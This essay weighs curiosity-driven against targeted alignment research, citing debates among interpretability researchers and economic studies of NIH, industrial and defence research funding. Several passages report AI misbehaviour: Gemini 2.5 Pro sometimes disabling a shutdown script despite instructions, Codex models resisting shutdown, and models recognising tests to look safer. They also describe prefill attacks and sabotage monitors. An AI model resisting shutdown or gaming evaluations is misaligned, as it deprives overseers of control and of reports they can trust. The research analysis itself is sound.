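Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, defends fundamental research on different grounds. In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the 2025 post by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, he objected to choosing projects by their "theory of change", an account of the steps by which research will lead to a benefit. He argued that it is nearly impossible to give such an account in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had invented it, and the same is true of Darwin and evolution. Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton and Darwin considering only plans that would pay off within ten years.

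David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory, made a similar case at a workshop that December. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compared pragmatic interpretability to the Venetian glass industry around 1600, whose craftsmen had learned to make excellent spectacles. Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope and showed the city's senators ships hours before they became visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, which had no such practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter.

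A reader replied that Galileo was hardly acting out of idle curiosity, since he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed and added a passage on the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. The corrected story is a better guide for research. Galileo couldn't have written a theory of change, but he had a question and could tell when an observation was relevant to it. He also depended on an industry that had spent years improving lenses for practical reasons.

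Ngo's examples show that a great discovery can have uses its discoverer did not foresee, but, like the stories that Yaqub sorted, they do not show how often curiosity leads to such a discovery. His argument also assumes that alignment needs a discovery of this size. Ngo thinks that it probably does, or at least that counting on anything less means counting on luck. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he praises a research organisation called Resolution for taking seriously the idea that deep, principled theories of intelligence are waiting to be discovered. Nanda's team, by contrast, tentatively thinks that networks contain some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb on which interpretability has made little progress. If that is right, a discovery about neural networks on the scale of Newton's might explain the legible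 structure and still leave plenty of room for unexpected behaviour.

Bau has another reason to pursue curiosity, because AI gives scientists a second example of intelligence to take apart. He wants to know what thinking is even if the answer has no practical use. That is a good reason for a university or a science foundation to pay for the work, but a funder trying to reduce harm from AI would need another.

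Ngo also made a harsher claim, that whole areas of the field "are not even aspiring" to do work that could solve misalignment. His examples included evaluations of dangerous capabilities, forecasting, alarming demonstrations and attempts to pass legislation. He first wrote that almost the entire field seemed to be working on a persuasive memo for politicians, then changed this to most of the field. When others objected, he divided the work into work that pays off mainly through politics, engineering to make models more aligned, and science. He wanted more science, which he recognised by two signs: it could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it worked, people would know in advance that it had.

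Nobody in the discussion counted how many researchers do each kind of work, so the claim about most of the field is an impression. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenarios of future AI development were on Ngo's list, answered that he was making ambitious plans to solve approximately all the problems. The claim also matters less to someone who thinks politics can reduce the danger. A researcher whose evidence persuades a government to delay a dangerous system gives others more time to solve misalignment.

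### The DeepMind team's method

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post that Ngo was answering, describes how Nanda's team now chooses its projects. The team recommends starting with a "North Star", a goal on the critical path to AGI going well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Since nobody can study future models, researchers then pick a proxy task on a current one, such as taking a model that behaves better under test and trying to suppress the difference. They first try the simplest methods, including rewording the prompt and reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and develop something more elaborate only when those fail.

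The team's investigation of shutdown resistance shows the advantage of this order. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was working through a set of maths problems when it learned that asking for the next problem would lead to its being shut down. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be switched off. They added a sentence to the prompt stating that shutdown took priority, and it complied every time. No examination of its internal activity was necessary. (Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that sentence, so the explanation does not cover every model.)

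The method allows curiosity-driven work within limits. An exploratory project should begin in a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, and it should have a deadline, ideally two weeks for this team. By then the researchers should look for a task on which their insight makes a difference, though they need not have predicted which one. If they can't find one, they should move on, though they may extend the deadline once first.

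The team's reasons come partly from disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which they worked on for much of 2024. They now think that testing these tools on tasks from the start would have shown sooner whether they were useful. They also want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they give substantial weight to AGI arriving in two to five. They expect research with frequent feedback to progress faster even if AGI is twenty years away. Nanda described two benefits of this feedback in a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Objective tests help researchers avoid false conclusions, and well-chosen proxies help them avoid true but useless findings.

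The first benefit applies just as much to basic science, and a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one experiment that the team admires, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. The task was still an imperfect proxy, because the colleagues' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a few of their solutions amounted to a clever search through text. The team also warns that a lie detector that catches models thinking "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

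Their recommendation about the next researcher has less evidence behind it than their advice about feedback. They expect curiosity-driven science to be over-represented relative to its value because many researchers find it the most appealing work. But they call it a fair objection that ambitious reverse-engineering may not be overcrowded, and say they find it pretty hard to tell. They also concede that basic science might have heavier tails, with the most important insights coming from exploration that nobody could have planned. The team disagrees about how much priority to give such work but agrees that some fraction of the field should ideally do it. In the worked model, heavy tails did not by themselves favour general research, so the concession weakens their case less than it may seem to.

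Nanda had reached much of this position by July 2025, when he told Wiblin that no single method would guarantee safety and that the field needed a portfolio of imperfect ones. He had once thought interpretability had a low chance of being enormously important, but now thought it had a high chance of being moderately important. He also thought it was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that interpretability would be worth funding if it helped with the powerful systems that come before superintelligence, even if it did nothing to make superintelligence itself safer. This argument is much less reassuring to people who think nearly all the danger lies in superintelligence.

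Google DeepMind's broader plan also starts from particular dangers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published by Rohin Shah and colleagues in April 2025, divides the risks into misuse by people, misalignment, mistakes, and structural problems that arise when many people and systems interact, and concentrates on the first two. Against misalignment, it proposes training that makes the model itself safer, backed by monitoring and access controls that limit the harm if the training fails. Interpretability has a supporting role. Because AGI might arrive soon, the plan favours measures that engineers could quickly add to existing training methods. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Shah compares using AI systems for alignment research to hiring staff. He writes that hiring gets more of the work done but that calling it his safety plan would be very misleading, and he points instead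 to the paper's section on misalignment.

Some high-level targeted mitigations are quite broad. For example, a monitor that watches an AI agent for sabotage may catch it whether the cause is a hidden goal or a misunderstanding. Such a defence offers some protection even when the cause of a harm is unforeseen, but much less when nobody thought to monitor for the harm itself.

### Where to put the test

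Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic, does similar work in a different order. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team picks an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries whatever tools seem promising until it understands what is going on. It can often then apply the insight to a practical task. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

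The main example Nanda's team gives of the pragmatic approach is the work by Lindsey's team to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness. The example shows that interpretability skills can solve a pressing problem, but not that researchers should start by choosing a proxy task, since Lindsey's team generally doesn't work that way. Nanda's team recognises that Lindsey's team is unusually successful at exploration. They think its strengths justify relaxing their own rules, but that few of their readers are in the same position.

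In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), Yogesh argues against trying to combine the two aims. He imagines two scoreboards, one for what researchers have learned about a model and another for how far they have improved some measure of safety. Working with a model's internal activity takes extra effort. If researchers who do it have to compete on the second scoreboard with people who only adjust prompts or training data, the surviving projects will be those that beat the simple methods, whether or not anyone learned anything from them. Yogesh advises researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

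Yogesh's example is a recent method in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. Its creators acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of the activity led to a given description, and that the describing model might infer things the activity does not contain. Yogesh concludes that the method doesn't provide a real explanation, and that it may also be unsafe as a monitor because it could report thoughts the other model never had. A good task could expose the second problem, though. Researchers could plant a known thought in a model, or remove one, and see whether the description changes.

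Nanda's team would accept a correct, non-trivial prediction about a model as a proxy task, so their method can count understanding as progress. But they also think interpretability contributes to safety mostly through better methods, because discoveries about today's models will rarely be useful in themselves. A manager who believes that will tend to reward methods that outperform the alternatives. Yogesh's worry is therefore a reasonable and testable prediction about incentives. If he is right, projects that explain something without improving a safety measure should become rarer at laboratories that adopt the pragmatic approach.

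### The argument over incremental progress

Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, gave the most sustained reply to Ngo in the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He wrote that the "vast, vast majority" of progress in the world comes from approaches Ngo would call marginalist, so anyone who thinks such approaches can succeed should generally lean towards them. He named several that could prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring a model's chain of thought and AI control, which means limiting what a system could do even if it were hostile. He did not think these approaches were worthless just because people might not know in advance that they would work.

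The claim about progress supports targeted mitigation less than it first appears to. Shah himself pointed out that "engineering" in Ngo's sense covers much of what most people call science, including a lot of academic work, and it would probably cover a careful study of why a model blackmails. Most progress may well be incremental, but incremental work can aim at understanding as easily as at fixing a known fault.

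Ngo answered that he did not believe everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence, and he put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. He thought a contribution had to be principled to be reliably positive. Only interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers) seemed reliably good to him. He was unsure whether most of the rest of the field helped, did harm or made no difference on average.

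Shah found this combination of beliefs strange, because in a complicated situation where success and failure are both quite possible, many modest improvements should each raise the chance of success. That would not be true if there were, say, a 70% chance that everything would go well almost regardless of what anyone did and a 30% chance that everything would go badly, but few people believe this. Shah also accepted that any part of the field, including science, has at least a 10% chance of making matters worse, but he thought the expected benefit was still substantial. He is right about that, because requiring near-certainty of a positive effect would rule out almost every way of helping. His reasoning does not settle how much effort should go to science, since scientific projects can also be modest improvements.

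Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for changing course publicly, then pointed out that he had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, and had been sceptical of the mechanistic kind for years. He considered the disappointing outcome entirely foreseeable. He thought the field should examine how one approach had dominated for so long, and he blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, a pioneer of the approach.

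Whether or not it is right about the field's sociology, this complaint is about concentration. If hundreds of people followed one method because they admired its founder, the field put too much of its effort into a single approach. When a few projects produce most of the value, research does best if it is spread across many independent approaches. The same problem would arise if researchers now adopted proxy tasks because they admire Nanda.

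Another commenter accepted that curiosity drives discovery but asked whether it was also what "got humanity into its current mess". The commenter suggested that curiosity had been the main force behind AI progress until commercial motives took over in the last few years, so encouraging more of it could do harm, even among safety researchers. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, whereas modern deep learning researchers had paused that effort to improve scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct after the fact. He suggested testing this one by finding out whether researchers had once avoided deep learning because it explained so little, but he hadn't looked into it.

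### When understanding makes AI more capable

A common objection to research for understanding is that people who know how a system works can also make it more powerful. The worry about curiosity is a general form of this objection. MIRI took the risk seriously enough to check its work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, for dangers before releasing it. Similar fears were one reason it kept its later research private. Secrecy limits this risk, but it also prevents other safety researchers from checking the results or building on them.

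*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives several examples of interpretability improving AI systems. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found a way to see which parts of an image a network was responding to, and used it to build a better image classifier. More recently, researchers found "induction heads", small mechanisms that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in its text. That discovery helped others design H3 and BASED, two alternatives to the standard architecture for language models. The paper uses these examples to defend interpretability against the charge that it has produced nothing useful. But people who worry about how fast AI is advancing can use the same examples to argue against interpretability research, because they show it helping to improve AI systems.

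These contributions look small compared with the effect of larger models and more data. Targeted work has spillovers too. Training models on human feedback makes them more obedient, but also much better at carrying out tasks. Methods that help people catch an AI system's mistakes can also produce better data for training the next one. The objection therefore favours targeted mitigation only if understanding speeds up capabilities more for each unit of safety it provides, and nobody has measured that ratio for either kind of work.

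In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues measured how closely language models' scores on safety benchmarks follow their general ability. They combined each model's scores on standard ability tests into one number and compared it with the model's safety scores. Many safety scores followed ability closely, including those on a well-known test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Bias scores showed little relation to ability, and hazardous knowledge about weapons increased with it. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting an ordinary gain in capability as an advance in safety. They recommended that safety researchers concentrate on goals that general progress would not achieve on its own.

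The models in that study are now old, so its correlations are of historical interest. Its reasoning also has limits. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, whatever the cause. A correlation across models doesn't measure what any particular safety project contributed, and a benchmark that produced random numbers would show no correlation. But the recommendation makes sense for anyone deciding where to put the next researcher, because a philanthropist adds little by paying to improve a score that companies will improve anyway by building better models.

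Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate of 0% was misleading in this way, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Proxy tasks need protection against this as much as published benchmarks do.

Ngo argues against classifying research by whether it will advance safety or capabilities, because important findings often have effects that nobody expected. He looks instead for research that focuses on worst-case behaviour and takes a scientific approach. The first criterion is a sensible filter because ordinary commercial research mostly improves average performance, but a good deal of research that companies would be happy to use also meets the second. Ngo has become worried that Resolution's plan to automate alignment research will advance capabilities, because building an automated alignment researcher is so similar to building an automated capabilities researcher.

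### Disagreements about facts and about style

Some of these disputes are about facts and predictions, most obviously timelines. Nanda's team writes that readers who are confident AGI is far away will not share some of their urgency, and for such readers Ngo's objection to ten-year plans is stronger. But short timelines do not automatically favour targeted research. One commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that if there is too little time to do the necessary work, researchers should consider moving into policy and activism to gain more time.

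Another factual dispute is whether dangerous systems will resemble today's. The team expects the first truly dangerous ones to be fairly similar to current language models, at least if they arrive soon. If they are very different, nearly all experimental safety work loses value, and foundational research may hold up better. But foundational research would lose some value too, since much of what interpretability researchers have learned does not carry over from one kind of network to another. The team suggests that people who expect very different systems study problems that have stayed relevant for years across many designs, such as how networks represent more concepts in their activity than they have separate places for.

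People who expect broadly similar systems can still disagree about which present-day tasks resemble future ones. For example, a prefill attack forces a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and lets it continue. This works well on current models, but a commenter predicted that it would stop working as models became more aware of their situation, and proposed testing it on models that researchers had deliberately made aware of such attacks. The reply was that artificial models are good for testing one specific, expected property, but that open-ended exploration of them may reveal only their quirks. Researchers will be able to check the prediction about prefill attacks on later models, but they can't settle most of the thread's other arguments this way.

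Nanda and Lindsey work on similar models with similar tools, both care about pre-release audits, and both check their insights on a task at the end. They differ over how much the task should guide the work before then, and the right answer probably depends on the researcher. Nanda's team says that exploration takes more "research taste", the ability to sense which problems will be worth the effort. The team advises anyone who has gone through several rounds of exploration without validating anything to switch to focused projects for a while and come back with better skills.

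## Statistical studies of research funding in other fields

In medicine, where records are unusually good, economists have tried to measure how often research of a given kind proves useful. A funder can't learn this from Ngo's historical examples or Shah's general impression of how progress happens. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for 28% of American medical research in 2008, keeps data on its grants. Scientists name those grants in their articles, and companies cite the articles in their patents. An economist can therefore start with all the grants, including those that led nowhere, and count how many contributed to a commercial invention, which isn't possible with Yaqub's collected stories.

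### Using luck to isolate the effect of money

If well-funded areas of medicine produce more patents, that is weak evidence that the funding caused them, because money goes to areas that already look promising. After the leukaemia drug Gleevec succeeded, for example, both NIH and private companies had reason to spend more on cell signalling in cancer. Patents in that area might then have risen along with public funding even if the public money had achieved nothing. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided this problem by using a quirk in how NIH awards grants.

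NIH has 27 institutes and centres, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body. Separate committees of scientists judge the applications. Each committee covers a scientific topic, so the one on cell signalling sees applications about many diseases. Azoulay and colleagues sorted 153,076 grants awarded between 1980 and 2005 into 14,085 groups by institute, committee and year. One group might be cancer research on cell signalling in 1995. This fine sorting let them adjust for a disease becoming more common or a scientific method becoming more popular, since either would affect many groups at once.

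The researchers still had to rule out that a particular combination of disease and method had become more promising. Committees rank the applications they receive, and each institute then funds applications in rank order until its money runs out. Because each committee ranks only its own applications, two equally good ones from different committees can end up on opposite sides of the cutoff.

Azoulay and colleagues examined whether groups of grant applications that received extra money by chance went on to produce more patents. They calculated each group's windfall using the 25 applications on each side of an institute's funding cutoff. Suppose, for example, that ten cancer applications are close to the cutoff, five just above it and five just below, and that each asks for $2 million. Half are about cell signalling and half about tumour physiology, and on average the committees have scored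 and ranked the two sets equally. If only chance decides which applications succeed, each topic should expect $5 million. If two cell signalling applications and three tumour physiology applications succeed, cell signalling receives $1 million less than expected and tumour physiology has a windfall of $1 million.

They also checked that the windfalls were due to luck. If windfalls reflected a field's growing popularity, those in the year before or after should also have predicted a group's funding, but they did not. Among successful applications near the cutoff, better-ranked ones did not lead to noticeably more articles or patents than worse-ranked ones.

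Azoulay and colleagues traced patents to grants by linking each grant to the articles that acknowledged it, and each article to the patents that cited it. If a patent for a heart stent cited research funded by a diabetes grant, they credited that grant, however many years had passed. They also made a wider count that included any patent citing articles on similar subjects, whether or not NIH had funded those articles. This wider total would not change if public money merely replaced what companies would have spent anyway.

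An extra $10 million for a research area raised the total number of private-sector patents by about 2.7, or one for every two or three grants. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to a little over five. A comparison that adjusted for the same things but did not rely on windfalls gave a more precise estimate of 3.6 patents, though it is more open to the objection about promising fields.

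### Patents for other diseases

Azoulay and colleagues also assigned each patent to a main disease, based on which institute had funded the most articles the patent cited. The extra $10 million produced about 1.4 patents for the disease whose institute had provided the money and 2.2 for other diseases. These figures add up to more than the overall estimate of 2.7, and both are uncertain, so the safest conclusion is that about half of the benefit went to other diseases. For instance, the National Cancer Institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos that helps people who work on regenerating tissue.

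This is the closest available measure of how useful research is outside its intended purpose. It covers thousands of projects, includes the failures, and comes from something close to a random experiment. But most of the other diseases were already well known when NIH awarded the grants. The equivalent in alignment would be research on blackmail that helped against sabotage, both of which are already on developers' lists. Research that helped against an unforeseen failure would be more like research that contributed to treating a disease nobody had identified when the grant was awarded. The data begin in 1980, a year before doctors first described AIDS, so they may include a few such cases, but the study does not count them separately.

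The result also gives no direct support to general understanding over targeted mitigation, because Azoulay and colleagues compared areas that received more money with areas that received less, not basic projects with targeted ones. Most NIH institutes cover a disease or a part of the body, but that is a poor guide to the projects they fund, because most of the money goes to basic research and only about a third to clinical work. The spillovers would count in favour of general understanding if they came mostly from basic projects, and in favour of targeted work if projects aimed at one disease also produced them.

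The second possibility matters for the worked model, which assumed that targeted effort does nothing about unforeseen failures. If targeted effort instead reduces them half as fast as general effort does, the best share for targeted work rises from 0.23 to about 0.55 when named threats make up half the risk. Someone who cites the NIH figures to show that research has unexpected benefits should also ask which kind of research produced them.

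### Disease-oriented grants and the rest

In *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) examined 365,380 grants, almost all of those NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4% led directly to a patent, usually one held by a university or hospital, but 31% led to articles that companies cited in their own patents. Counting only the scientists' patents would therefore have missed most of the benefit.

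One study of medical research grants classified a grant as disease-oriented if software could match its abstract to at least one disease in the National Library of Medicine's list of subject terms. Half the grants met this test. Companies' patents cited research from 35% of the disease-oriented grants and 30% of the others. The two groups eventually did about equally well on patents for approved drugs, but the grants that were not disease-oriented took longer to produce results and continued producing them for longer.

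"Basic" has no agreed definition, so Li and colleagues tried several other definitions. Grants with abstracts about humans did no better than other grants. Research that NIH had specifically requested did about as well as research that scientists had proposed themselves, though the requested research did slightly better on approved drugs. Among projects not aimed at a disease, those on viruses, bacteria and other simple organisms were almost as likely to contribute to a patent as those on more complex animals.

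Li and colleagues concluded that basic research was nearly as productive as applied research, and found little evidence that it was much more productive. Their conclusion fits the data, but the comparison is weaker than the one based on windfalls because scientists were not randomly assigned to work on a disease. The labels may also be unreliable. A biologist who studies yeast and applies to the National Cancer Institute has good reason to mention cancer in the abstract. This would put some basic projects in the disease-oriented group and make the two percentages closer than they would be with accurate labels.

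A grant with one minor citation also counts the same in these percentages as a grant behind several important drugs. If a few projects produce most of the value, two kinds of research could have nearly equal success rates and very different total benefits. Comparing approved drugs is a partial check, and the two kinds of research did about equally well on that measure too.

The largest body of evidence from medicine does not show that either general or targeted research is several times as useful as the other. This is a reason for alignment funders to start by assuming that the two are about equally useful. A funder who believes the gap is that large needs an argument specific to AI.

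### What patents miss and how long they take

A company applies for a patent when it expects to make money from an invention. A defence against an AI failure can be valuable without anyone wanting to patent it, as with the training method that Kutasov and colleagues published. A study of alignment along the same lines would need to start with the safeguards companies use and trace them back to the research behind them. It would also need to count the harms those safeguards prevented, even though prevented harms leave no record.

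Even within medicine, patents are a rough measure. Applicants cite articles partly for legal reasons, so a citation does not always mean that the inventors learned from the article. But citations also miss the contribution of scientists who train on an NIH grant and then take their skills to a company. Most patents also have little to do with successful treatments. Twenty years after an award, fewer than 5% of grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug. In the windfall study, an extra $10 million led to only 0.08 patents associated with advanced drug candidates. The evidence is therefore weakest for the rare inventions that matter most, which is a problem for anyone interested in catastrophic risk.

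The benefits are also slow to arrive. Li and colleagues followed NIH grants for up to 25 years. Only 20% of the grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had produced research relevant to a patent after ten years. For grants from the early 1990s, the share was approaching 40%. The delay varied a lot by subject. After about 15 years, patents had cited work from over 60% of the grants made by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, but from only 20% of those made by the National Institute of Mental Health.

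Alignment research probably takes less time to become useful than medical research. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, whereas an AI company can try a new finding on its next model, as Anthropic did when it used a steering vector in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If alignment research took as long as medical research, much of what people start now would be too late on the short timelines that Nanda's team takes seriously, and even on Ord's longer ones. Work without a specific target may still take longer to become useful than targeted work in AI, as it does in medicine. If so, a near deadline is a reason to do less of it, even when its eventual benefits are just as large.

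### A growth model fitted to French firms

The strongest statistical case for shifting money towards basic research comes from industry. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that firms fail to capture 68% of basic research's cross-industry spillovers. The estimate comes from a model of the whole economy in which both firms and public laboratories do research. In the model, a basic discovery can lead to better products in many industries, while applied research improves products in the industry it targets.

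Akcigit and colleagues fitted the model to 13,708 annual records of French firms from 2000 to 2006. The French research ministry asks firms to report their spending on basic and applied research separately. Firms that operate in more industries devote a larger share to basic research, as Nelson's argument predicts. The economists used the strength of that pattern to help estimate how much a typical firm loses because it does not operate in the industries where its discoveries would be useful. They used patent citations to estimate how much each kind of research contributes to later inventions.

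The model implies that firms do too little basic research and too much applied research. Basic discoveries make applied projects more profitable, and firms competing for those profits do more applied research than is good for the economy as a whole. The ideal total amount of research is not much larger than the actual total, so the main problem is how firms divide it. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that the wrong division does as much harm as losing 4.6 percentage points of consumption.

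Subsidising all private research at the same rate would help little, because it would also pay for more of the applied work that firms already overdo. The best policy in the model subsidises basic research by 49% and applied research by 11%. This would give firms a reason to describe applied projects as basic, but most of the benefit remains as long as they mislabel fewer than about half of them. That is encouraging for funders of alignment research, where projects are at least as easy to mislabel.

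The percentages should not be applied to alignment. Akcigit and colleagues show that their model could have produced too much or too little of either kind of research, so their result depends partly on the French data. But the main version of the model assumes that applied research helps only the industry it is aimed at, which makes basic research look better, although they relax this assumption in one of their checks. In medicine, research that NIH funded through disease institutes often helped with other diseases, and the same may be true of applied research in industry.

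Market incentives are a bigger obstacle to applying the French result to alignment research. Firms do too much applied research because customers pay for improved products. The result therefore gives philanthropists a reason to avoid targeted work that customers already want, such as stopping a chatbot from inventing legal cases, but not targeted work against dangers that customers do not notice.

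### Paying scientists to change direction

A funder that thinks effort is wrongly divided has to persuade researchers to work on something else. NIH tries to do this by setting money aside for a chosen topic and inviting applications, often to fill gaps in its portfolio. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how scientists respond by comparing the topic of each invitation with the scientists' earlier publications.

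Scientists were very reluctant to change research topics. They valued staying one standard deviation closer to their previous work as much as a fourfold increase in expected funding. A standard deviation is a modest distance. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in the same species. A more typical one, about one standard deviation further away, would be to test a DNA vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys.

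The size of the budget had some influence on who applied, but much less than the subject did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to an invitation had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers found that the scientists who pursued these grants seemed to be more productive, possibly by enough to outweigh the extra cost of targeted funding.

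Researchers who do move tend to have less influence with their new work. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found this in every field it examined and at every career stage. The most relevant case for alignment is the COVID-19 pandemic, when an urgent threat drew in scientists from other fields. Those who switched to the disease had a 61% lower "hit rate", a measure based on how often other papers cite their work, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus*. Citations are a questionable way to judge emergency research, since a modest study that arrives in time can be more useful than an admired one that arrives too late. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), published by the Unjournal, also suggests that the timing of rewards and changes in what journals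 prefer might explain part of the pattern.

Evidence from machine learning points the other way. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed more than 5,000 researchers through the period after 2012, when an image-recognition network called AlexNet set off the boom in deep learning. Those who stayed closest to their earlier work published more papers, but the papers had less impact. Researchers who had already been successful were slower to adapt. When a field changes this quickly, expertise loses its value, and staying with the same work has drawbacks, as switching does.

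Alignment researchers work in that kind of field, so moving between general understanding and targeted mitigation may be easier for them than Myers's figure suggests. The difficulty also depends on the move. Someone who examines a model's internal activity and someone who trains it to resist blackmail may use the same models and much of the same software. A mathematician who studies idealised decision-makers would have to learn far more before doing either job.

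Recruiting newcomers avoids moving established researchers, but changing subject also sets students back. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants from other disciplines were at a disadvantage in admission to doctoral programmes. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than students who had stayed in their discipline, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage at admission. This suggests that established researchers in a young field like alignment could do a lot to widen the choice of recruits by vouching for outsiders, though not that the outsiders would do better work.

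### Long appointments and short grants

A funder can also leave the choice of topic to the researchers. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder that supports people rather than projects, with NIH-funded scientists who had similarly strong records. The institute tolerates early failure, judges its scientists over the long run and lets them change direction. NIH grants had shorter review cycles, required scientists to promise results in advance and were hard to renew after a project failed. Compared with the NIH group, the institute's scientists went on to publish influential articles at a much higher rate, and their research moved into newer subjects.

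The institute chooses people it expects to excel, and matching them with researchers who have similar past achievements cannot account for everything its selectors knew. The institute also offers freedom, patience and generous funding together, so the study cannot show which of these made the difference. The study compares ways of funding science rather than subjects of research, and a researcher with years of freedom might spend them on a general theory of how networks learn or on a better defence against one kind of sabotage.

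The study is more relevant to how researchers organise exploration. Nanda's team recommends a deadline of about two weeks for exploratory projects, which is an extreme form of the short review cycle. The medical evidence suggests that such a rule would prevent some of the best work by people who have already shown they explore well, and the team does make an exception for Lindsey's group. The evidence is much less informative about newcomers, because the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed only scientists who already had impressive records. The benefits of a long appointment take years to appear, so the case for one is weaker if dangerous systems could arrive before it ends.

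## Case histories from weapons, medicine and vaccines

Before economists could match thousands of grants to patents, government agencies tried to estimate the value of basic research by choosing successful inventions and tracing the research behind them. Two American agencies did this in the late 1960s and reached opposite conclusions.

### Weapons and Project Hindsight

The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963 and wanted to know which kinds of research had been worth the money. Raymond Isenson, an army colonel, directed a study to find out. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) is his final report.

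Isenson's teams of scientists and engineers studied 20 systems, among them the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft, a torpedo and a night-vision scope. They compared each system with the one it replaced and looked for science and technology that only the newer one used. They traced each advance back to the people who first had the idea and tested it. With about three months per system, they documented 710 of these "events", perhaps a third to a half of what a more thorough search would have found. They left out anything from before 1945.

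In a 1967 article in *Science*, Isenson and Chalmers Sherwin, who had overseen the project at the Pentagon, classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. About two events, or 0.3% of the total, came from undirected science, meaning research done to expand knowledge without an assigned problem. A recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the events.

Isenson warned against using this finding to judge basic science. He doubted that people looking for a smaller amplifier could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics. He also identified four groups of scientific work that many of the weapons relied on, including information theory and transistor technology. Most of that work was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail the problems design engineers faced. Much of it belongs in Pasteur's box in Stokes's scheme.

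The project also showed how often targeted work runs into unexpected problems. Developers began at least three of the systems after being wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge already existed. For the Lance missile, 41% of the events happened after development had started, as did 60% of those for Minuteman II. Isenson attributed this to engineers extrapolating too optimistically from earlier systems. A funder of targeted AI defences should expect something similar and reserve money for research questions that appear only once the work is under way.

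### The National Science Foundation's reply

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which mainly funds basic research, answered with its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). *TRACES* covers five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping molecules in a frozen gas). It sorts the events behind each one into non-mission research, mission-oriented research, and development.

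An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) compares the two projects. The TRACES researchers traced some events back to the 1850s and classed about 70% of all events as non-mission. Their history of ferrites, for example, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, continues through magnetic theory, ceramics and telecommunications, and ends in the early 1950s, when computer makers first used the materials commercially.

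Critics of Hindsight blamed its short time window, and the TRACES data let us estimate how much the window mattered. Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. If TRACES had found 100 events, 70 of them non-mission, and had excluded everything more than 20 years before the innovation, it would have kept 21 of the non-mission events and about 19 of the other 30, or more if development events came later than mission-oriented ones. The non-mission share would have fallen from 70% to roughly half. The window therefore explains part of the disagreement, but it can't bring the share close to Hindsight's 0.3%.

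The choice of starting point probably explains more. Hindsight counted only what distinguished a new weapon from an old one, so it left out Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, which both generations of missile depended on. TRACES chose inventions that were new in themselves, so its count included all the background science. It also stopped when each product was introduced, so it missed the later engineering.

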